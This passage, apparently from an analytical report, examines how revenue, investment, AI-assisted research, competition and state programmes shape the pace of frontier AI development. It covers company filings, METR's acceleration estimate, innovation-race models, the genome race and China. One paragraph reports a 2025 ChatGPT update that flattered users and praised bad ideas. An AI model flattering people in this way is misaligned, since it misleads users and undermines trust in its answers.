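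The example treats *r* as fixed, but *r* depends on what rivals do. When customers switch companies, *r* falls at the one they leave and rises at the one they join, so the loop can look stronger at a single company than it is for the whole industry.

### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a share sale, as part of its application to list on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion and it spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.08 of revenue for every dollar.

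Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) quotes the main figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue reached $16.96 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching scheme.

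Operating profit is calculated after research spending, so Anthropic's sales in the second quarter covered its research and its other running costs, even though both were growing fast. That puts it close to the third row of the table. Without the non-cash charges, it would also have made a profit in the third quarter.

But other companies had paid for most of the machines. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half was only $482 million, because its cloud providers usually buy and install the chips, which make up most of the cost of a data centre. Outside money still helps pay for the computing, but much of it comes through the cloud providers and their lenders. Tully reports that Anthropic has now begun to buy some chips itself.

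Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments run over roughly two decades, but some contracts are much shorter, including one with SpaceX that the investment firm InterCapital lists as ending in 2029. InterCapital describes Anthropic's position as a race between revenue that depends on customer usage and a compute bill fixed by contract. Tully counted $630 billion in contracts in the October filing, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that amount.

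Anthropic can make such promises because investors expect its revenue to keep growing. InterCapital puts its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $47 billion in May 2026, which is growth of nearly 15-fold a year. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that range, revenue would have to grow only about 1.5- or 1.6-fold a year from its third-quarter level. Investors had therefore assumed a sharp slowdown, though Anthropic hoped for a valuation about twice as high in its share sale.

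Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. The main effect of that money so far may have been to persuade suppliers to sign long contracts.

### OpenAI

OpenAI depends much more on investors. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) describes leaked accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. The direct cost of providing its products was $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing cost another $5.73 billion, which left nothing for the $19.18 billion spent on research and development. In the example's terms, *m* was about zero.

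Even without marketing costs, OpenAI's growth factor would have been about 0.7. The company spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 and had revenue of $13.07 billion the next year, or about $1.70 for each research dollar. After direct costs, 43 per cent of that revenue remained. Because the growth factor was below 1, investors in effect paid for all of the nearly 2.5-fold growth in OpenAI's research budget in 2025. This calculation is rough because revenue in 2025 also came from older research and from ChatGPT's fame.

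*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. The adjusted figures in the table leave out some costs, such as non-cash charges.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Growth since a year earlier | 12-fold | Almost 3-fold |
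| Adjusted operating result, as a share of revenue | 15% profit | 109% loss |

The table slightly favours Anthropic, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's adjusted loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before, but it fell as a share of revenue from the previous quarter's 150 per cent, so the company's economics are improving, though slowly.

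Since then OpenAI's sales have stopped growing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Its quarterly results were running nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

Sales depend heavily on which company has the better model. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its new models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue jumped that quarter after it released new models and cut its prices. Profit therefore gives each company a strong reason to improve its models quickly, but some of the winner's revenue would otherwise have funded a rival's research. The two companies together still earned between five and six times as much as a year earlier, so customers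 were not just switching between them.

### Data and faults

Besides money, deployment gives a company records of how people use its models. When a programmer accepts a suggested change, or rejects it and writes another, the company gets an example of good or bad work. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026, according to TechSpot, far more than any group of paid testers.

The data is less useful than one would expect from those numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally promised business customers not to train on their data unless the customers agree, which excludes some of the most valuable work. Users also reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT with a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

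The episode also shows how deployment exposes faults. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the problem became obvious only when millions of people used the model. A secret government laboratory would probably have found it later, or in the middle of an operation. Finding faults early speeds development, because the developer can correct the next model before spending more on training. But fixing a released product also slows development, because the engineers doing it are not working on its successor.

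### AI tools and the pace of research

A model can also speed up the company's own research when staff use it to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some specialists at a workshop saw this as the start of full automation and much faster progress, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

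Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

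METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models about twice as fast as before with AI's help, and about 1.2 times as fast without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The researchers also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

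Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate of 80 per cent. But METR published its conclusions with a clear account of what was missing, and it took no payment from Anthropic.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from money

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce such a result. Compute and better algorithms both improve models. If each supplies half of progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

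Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple formula that gives the two inputs equal weight,

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

With experimental compute unchanged, a threefold gain in algorithms requires nine times as much research labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own speed badly.

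Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experimental compute probably did not stay the same, because a company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. The formula he uses gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental compute 0.45. Labour alone would have to rise more than sevenfold to triple algorithmic progress, but a threefold rise in both would be enough. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

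This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, since compute for experiments is separate from compute for the final training run. But Tadepalli infers the extra spending from Anthropic's incentives, and METR saw internal data that he did not. If he is right, much of the speed-up came through the first part of the loop, because revenue and investors paid for the extra experiments, and a laboratory with equally good AI tools but a fixed budget would have gained much less.

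#### Google's different result

Google reported the opposite a month earlier. A heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

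Both findings could be true. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. A commenter made a similar point on a post about Anthropic's productivity by Thomas Kwa of METR. Google may be near this limit, while Anthropic may have automated more of the other half. The companies also measured different things, and Google assessed itself.

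The situation at Google may be changing. Its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a late November interview that AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

Anthropic's statements have moved the same way. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic warned in a filing on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the main threshold, and said in a further amendment on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

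A company can use a model for research without selling it. Anthropic's staff work with unreleased models, and a state laboratory could do the same. Sales help indirectly by paying for experiments and showing where the tools fail. If AI research comes to depend more on AI labour than on compute, a government will be able to gain speed from internal use of models almost as easily as a company.

### What customers cost

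Serving customers takes chips away from research, about half of them at OpenAI in 2025, but it brings in enough revenue to make up for this fairly quickly. Even if all of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter had served customers, it would have earned about $2 for each dollar spent on it. In principle, the revenue from a chip that serves customers this quarter can pay for two chips next quarter. Suppose two laboratories have 100 chips each. One uses half its chips for customers and quadruples its total each year, while the other uses all its chips for research and doubles its total each year. After one year each has 200 research chips, and after two years the first has 800 and the second has 400.

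Companies cannot always buy the chips they need. The $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute shows how quickly the price rises when a company needs capacity immediately. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, so it earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute, down from $2.08. When chips are scarce, extra revenue adds less to progress, and taking chips away from research slows progress more.

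Products also take up engineers who could otherwise do research, because someone has to build applications and reduce running costs. OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing rose fivefold in 2025, and in 2026 the company shut down its Sora video model to concentrate on products for programmers and businesses. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic will make its coding tool cheaper to run before making it more capable.

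Models that take less computing power to run also help research, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Customers pay for coding, which is also the skill laboratories most need to automate their own work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes automated AI research in its filing as central to its business and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. For now, the best-selling product also speeds up research, which may explain why commercial work has held companies back less than the chips and staff it uses would suggest.

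### Could a state be the customer?

A government could start this kind of loop by promising to buy AI, much as NASA promised to buy cargo flights from SpaceX. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, or nearly 12 per cent of the American defence appropriation. Congress could afford to spend that much to replace today's customers, but its spending would have to grow several-fold a year to match the recent growth in sales.

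Taxpayers' money spent on AI also doesn't automatically fund further spending on AI. A company that spends $1 million on AI and saves $2 million on other costs has more to spend on AI next year. A ministry that makes the same saving usually has to return the money or explain why it should keep it. Its budget grows only if officials and legislators agree that it should.

A state could also fund AI development from the growth AI produces, through taxes. If AI raised American GDP by 1 per cent, or about $320 billion, the federal government would collect roughly $54 billion more a year at current tax rates, enough to pay for a fair-sized project. But it would collect that money whoever built the AI, so the extra revenue is no reason for a state to build it instead of a company. The revenue would also take years to appear, while Anthropic's sales can grow within months of a release.

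A state would learn less from its own use of AI than a company learns from its customers. The US federal government has about two million civilian employees, compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and few of them could switch to another supplier if the model performed poorly. Military users would find faults that the public would not, such as failures when communications break down, so a state's data could still be valuable for weapons or intelligence work.

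The closest copy would be a state-owned company that sold AI to the public and kept the revenue. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, has financed its power system from sales and bonds since a 1959 law allowed it to. Congress also limited its borrowing, and in 1979 set the ceiling at $30 billion, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's commitments. A state AI company with similar independence could probably run the loop well, especially if it took over an existing laboratory and its customers. It would then have most of a private company's incentives, but politicians might interfere with its prices or choice of products.

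### If investors lose patience

Investors could stop investing before the loop can support itself, as they did with expert systems in the 1980s. The effect would differ greatly between companies. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, on the adjusted figures, and had $10 billion in revenue. If serving customers takes the same share of revenue as in 2025, about $4.3 billion would remain for everything else, including research. OpenAI now spends about $15 billion a quarter on everything else, so without new investment it would have to cut that spending by nearly three-quarters.

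Investors appear to have become more cautious. OpenAI has put off its share listing until 2027, and EconoTimes reports that the company is now seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both below its September targets. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last OpenAI less than six months, though it may have other reserves.

Anthropic could continue for much longer. Its adjusted results are positive, and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counts would pay for about three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even without any sales. Shareholders would also find it hard to force a change of direction because, under the terms in Anthropic's first filing, a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make new capital more expensive.

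Lenders to Anthropic's suppliers matter more. If they stopped financing data centres, Anthropic's compute could grow only as fast as its suppliers could fund from their own profits, however much revenue Anthropic had. In the worked example, a fall in the growth of research spending from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold delays each 16-fold increase in effective compute by about five months. The delay would be shorter if Anthropic could take over chips from weaker rivals, and longer if falling spending also reduced the number of experiments, as Tadepalli's argument implies.

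## Many rivals or one project

Competition and private ownership go together in AI today, but either can exist without the other. AT&T was a private monopoly. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Countries can also race each other without companies taking part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest between the United States and China, and leaves out private firms and smaller states. If rivalry makes AI companies fast, a government could create similar rivalry by funding several laboratories, and would lose that advantage if it merged them.

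### What rivalry gains and wastes

A company in a race loses more by waiting than a company with no rivals. If the leading position in some AI market is worth $100 billion and money earns 6 per cent a year, a company that is certain to get that position loses about half a billion dollars by arriving a month late. If the same delay cuts a racing company's chance of winning by two percentage points, it loses a further $2 billion on average. Rivals may also try methods that the managers of a single project would have rejected.

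But rivals divide the available chips, repeat one another's work and hide their results. Suppose three laboratories each test 100 different ideas, five in every 100 work, and each success makes training 10 per cent more efficient. If the laboratories keep their results secret, each has five improvements and trains about 1.6 times as efficiently as before. A single project that tested all 300 ideas would have 15 improvements and train about 4.2 times as efficiently. Real laboratories are less isolated, because staff change jobs and talk, so the gap is probably smaller.

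### The arithmetic of innovation races

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describes *n* identical firms racing for one prize. Each decides at the start how much to invest, and its investment buys a constant rate of success, *h*. The rate does not rise with time spent, just as the chance of rolling a six does not depend on earlier rolls. If the firms succeed or fail independently, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is

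expected wait = 1 / (n × h)

A firm with a success rate of 0.2 a year would take five years on average. Two such firms would take two and a half years, and four would take one and a quarter.

This assumes that each new firm brings its own resources. If the firms share a fixed pool of compute, the answer depends on how a firm's success rate changes with its compute. The table compares three cases. With proportional returns, half the compute gives half the rate. With diminishing returns, a quarter of the compute gives half the rate. With increasing returns, half the compute gives a quarter of the rate.

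| Number of firms | Each brings its own compute | Fixed pool, proportional returns | Fixed pool, diminishing returns | Fixed pool, increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| 4 | 1.25 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 20 years |

In the last column, four firms each have a quarter of the compute and one-sixteenth of the original rate, or 0.0125 a year. Their combined rate is 0.05 a year, so the average wait is 20 years.

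In Loury's model, returns can increase while a firm is small and diminish once it is large. Firms then have a most productive size, and progress is fastest when a fixed pool of chips is divided among teams of that size. If that size were two million chips, a pool of six million would support three teams. Nobody knows the most productive size for AI, but it probably grows as frontier models do, since some of the best algorithms showed their advantage only at large scale.

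By this calculation, one project that controls the whole pool can always be at least as fast as several rivals. It can divide into teams of the best size and let them share results, which rivals will not do. The case for many rivals therefore depends on factors the fixed-pool calculation leaves out, mainly whether competition attracts more money and effort, and whether a single management would let its teams disagree.

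Loury's model includes how much effort each firm makes. When another rival joins, each firm's chance of winning falls, so each invests less. Total effort still rises and the first success comes sooner, assuming that if one firm invests a little more, the others cut back only a little. The firms spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the harm it does to the others' chances. If returns to investment increase at first, firms also keep entering until no profit is left, and each is then smaller than its most productive size.

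Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, reach a similar result with two qualifications. First, competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond the level that is best for society, but competition in selling current products lowers innovation compared with a monopoly. AI companies compete in both ways, and low prices for current models leave them less money to develop the next ones. Second, a market may do research too quickly while taking too few risks. A race could then produce the next model sooner but still be slow to find an unusual method that works much better.

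Theory does not always favour more rivals. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* describes a market in which the number of firms affects neither the number of research projects nor the effort put into each, so a merger would leave the pace unchanged. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a merged laboratory would still run as many independent projects as the separate ones did. It probably would not, because managers who have just merged several teams usually want to remove duplication.

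### Speed and safety

The older models treat research as harmless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds the possibility that AGI causes a disaster. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and the chance that it ends in disaster rises. To see why, suppose that all the firms together have 100 units of speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total. With two equal firms, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. With ten equal firms, it raises the chance from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, almost twice the gain. A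 firm with no rivals is certain to win, so it would spend on speed only to get the benefits earlier.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Suppose winning without a disaster is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster costs every firm 300, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent whoever wins. On average, the winner gets 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, while a firm that stays out as a rival wins gets −90. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the winner. Dziuda makes the same point in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explaining that a firm outside the race would suffer from the disaster anyway.

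In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the market is above the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, since each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical size, they raise the risk, probably because firms with little to gain from AGI itself spend most of any extra money on beating the others. Limits on compute would therefore delay AGI in either kind of market, but could make it more dangerous where there are few firms.

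In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one project with the industry's resources would be slower than many firms because it would choose to spend more on safety. A government project that feared China would still have a rival, though, and might spend less on safety. The model uses no data, and it covers firms that divide resources but not the technical gains from one very large training run. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest several policies that could help in some circumstances, including mergers and a cautious public project that encourages private firms to be more careful.

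#### A model with numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the laboratories share.

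| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three laboratories, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
| One rule for all, set to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months |

A laboratory that slows down bears all of the harm to its own position but gets only part of the benefit of lower risk. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it cuts Gan's measure of accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 points. Three racing laboratories accept it only if it cuts the measure by at least 8.3 points, and 7.5 of those points come from the contest for the prize.

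The 18 months in the table are an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The other figures follow from that choice and from guesses about how quickly safety research reduces danger. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead the laboratories to spend that much on research. Gan also leaves out income from customers. Laboratories that spent 95 per cent of their compute on research and 5 per cent on safety would have nothing to sell and would need investors to pay for everything.

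In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a new firm takes a share of the existing resources, while in Gan's it brings its own chips. Neither model covers a state merger of today's laboratories, but Gan's equations allow a rough estimate. They assume that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If one project had the compute of all three laboratories and still spent half of it on research, it would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. Merging would therefore save five or six months, compared with the 51 months that separate racing from the common rule, so in this model the decision to hurry matters much more than the number of organisations.

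Gan also considers ending the contest by having every laboratory immediately publish whatever it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could get ahead, so the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice laboratories would publish late, keep some work private and inform foreign competitors. The model also makes shared progress depend on the laboratories' average research, not their total, so it leaves out the speed they would gain by combining discoveries. Open publication might slow the race less than Gan estimates, or even speed it up.

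Rivals could also slow down together without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that race while their systems are within the limits of known safety methods, then advance only as fast as those methods improve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan is less hopeful because rivals in the model's main case barely respond to a small act of restraint.

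### The race for the human genome

The closest historical test is the race to read the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The Human Genome Project, run mainly by American agencies with partners abroad, began in 1990. It was due to finish in 2005 and cost about $200 million a year, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of how the project shared its data. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that aimed to do the same job within three years.

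In September 1998 *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a press release from the American genome institute, NHGRI, reported that public databases held 180 million letters of human DNA, only about 6 per cent of the total. It also announced a new plan for the public project, which would produce a working draft of at least 90 per cent in 2001 and finish by the end of 2003. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the change as a response to Celera, in which the project asked for more money and gave priority to a rough draft.

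The work then moved quickly. The public project was two-thirds complete in April 2000, according to The Washington Times (2000), and had a rough draft that June. Celera and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, and the public project finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of its original target date.

Celera probably caused only part of that gain. The genome institute said its plan had taken a year and a half to prepare, which would mean that work began more than a year before Celera existed. Officials had an obvious reason to play down a competitor's influence, but the project had also beaten its earlier targets, and sequencing was becoming cheaper. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers attributed the faster schedule to Celera. It is easier to credit Celera with the decision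 to publish an early draft than with all of the earlier finish.

Celera also depended on the public project. Laboratories in the Human Genome Project posted new sequences online within 24 hours, so the company could use them for free. Celera read random fragments of DNA and combined them with the public data, as *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* explains. It then sold access to its database, mainly to drug companies. Richard Wilson, who helped run one of the public sequencing centres, complained to The Washington Times that Celera was repackaging the project's research and "locking it up". Wilson was a competitor, but Celera's three-year plan still does not show how long a company would have needed without public data.

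The two sides also did much of the same work. By Williams's count, the public project had sequenced all but about 1,700 (6 per cent) of the 27,900 known genes when Celera published its draft.

Williams used those genes to study what happened when a company restricted access to its results. From 2001, firms that wanted to develop products from a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence until the public project sequenced the same gene, which it had done for all of them by 2003. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

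To check whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting, Williams looked at whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer did worse. Both tests gave similar results to the simple comparison, and she concluded that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, even though everyone knew they would end within two years. Williams adds that if Celera made sequencing faster, research on the genome as a whole may still have started earlier than without the company.

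Competition between a company and a state project seems to have sped up the sequencing of the genome but somewhat hindered the work that followed. This result would apply best to a part of AI with a known method and a clear endpoint. Secrecy could do more harm in AI because companies there have no public competitor that will reproduce and publish their results within two years, though rivals do often rediscover them.

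### Merging the Western laboratories

Forethought, a research organisation, applies this question to AI in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note. It says that it is very unclear whether merging the projects would be good or bad. It leans against a merger, mainly because one project would hold too much power, so its view of speed is less one-sided than its conclusion.

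Forethought accepts that combining Western compute would speed up development, but expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off its chip supply. Pooling the frontier laboratories' compute would now save less than a year, so a merger that disrupted research for nine months could use up most of the gain before bureaucracy had any effect.

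China might also respond to an American merger by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. This would reduce or even reverse the American lead, but it could still make the first AGI arrive sooner, because both countries would be moving faster.

If the merger did lengthen the American lead, the United States would have room to slow down later, when the most dangerous systems were close. Forethought doubts that it would slow down, because politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. Rivalry would also persist within a single project, since its teams could still compete for chips and credit, while regulation could ease a race between separate companies. The practical difference between many projects and one might therefore be smaller than the models suggest.

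Forethought disputes the view that rising costs will leave only one project, arguing that the number depends on how revenue compares with the cost of training. If AGI brought in $250 billion and each project cost $100 billion, two firms that split the revenue would both make a profit, but a third would leave all of them with a loss. Competition law also discourages monopoly, and governments can get influence through contracts without needing a single project. But if training costs grow faster than revenue, the same calculation means that the number of projects will fall, which would reduce competition without any government decision.

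One company could also pull far ahead once AI does most AI research, because its better models would help it improve faster than the others. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew 16-fold a year, as in the example in the first section, buyers would be about ten months behind. They would still have a reason to race, but the leader would gain less by getting further ahead.

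## State-directed AI today: China and other government programmes

No government runs a single national project to build frontier AI, so nobody can check the estimates of what merging separate efforts into one would gain or lose. China is the closest existing comparison. Its government has published targets for AI since 2017, owns much of the banking and power industries, and can steer provinces and companies in ways the US government cannot. If state direction made AI development much faster, some sign of it should be visible there.

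### What the Chinese state pays for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. It set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Later that year the science ministry named four companies to a "national team", assigning self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. None was assigned general-purpose language models, though Google researchers had published the transformer a month before the plan came out.

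Much of the state's money reaches companies through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts in part of the capital and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to add the rest. The fund's managers then buy shares in firms in an industry the government has chosen. If a province contributes 2 billion yuan and others add 8 billion, the fund's headline size is 10 billion, five times what the province itself contributed.

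China's largest chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $100 billion in all. It has mostly backed chip factories and the firms that supply them. In January 2025 the state set up a separate national fund for AI, with 60 billion yuan.

Governments also make computing cheaper. Cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen give AI companies vouchers towards the cost of renting compute, and some inland provinces cut the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips. These subsidies probably speed up AI development only modestly. For example, a voucher covering 30 per cent of a start-up's bill would let it rent about 1.4 times as much compute on the same budget. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so this one-time gain would equal less than three months of growth.

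The Chinese government's newest programme, the AI Plus policy of August 2025, promotes the use of AI. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that both this policy and the 2017 plan aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

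### Who builds the Chinese models

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which China's science ministry and the city government support, made an early attempt at very large models. In June 2021 it released Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (adjustable settings), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although it used only some of them at a time. The model never became a widely used product. This was again a publicly funded project that trained people who did their best-known work at companies. Tang Jie, who led it, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who took part in it, later founded Moonshot AI.

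DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, began without state funding. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 and funded it entirely through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. Reporters that spring expected the state chip fund to lead DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders, but the South China Morning Post reported that Liang was the largest backer, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money.

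The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. The state therefore has a vote at DeepSeek, but Liang has kept control.

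DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in a second round in October, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the likely largest investors and says the money would pay for training, computing power and staff. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers have told investors that research will come before short-term sales. Few private companies can afford to do this, and Liang could because his hedge fund had already made him rich.

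The other leading developers are mostly commercial too. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and runs online shops, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which has city governments among its investors, makes GLM. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute sustain China's leading developers through heavy losses. The committees want Washington to act against these companies, so they have a reason to emphasise the state's role, but the DeepSeek round supports some of their argument.

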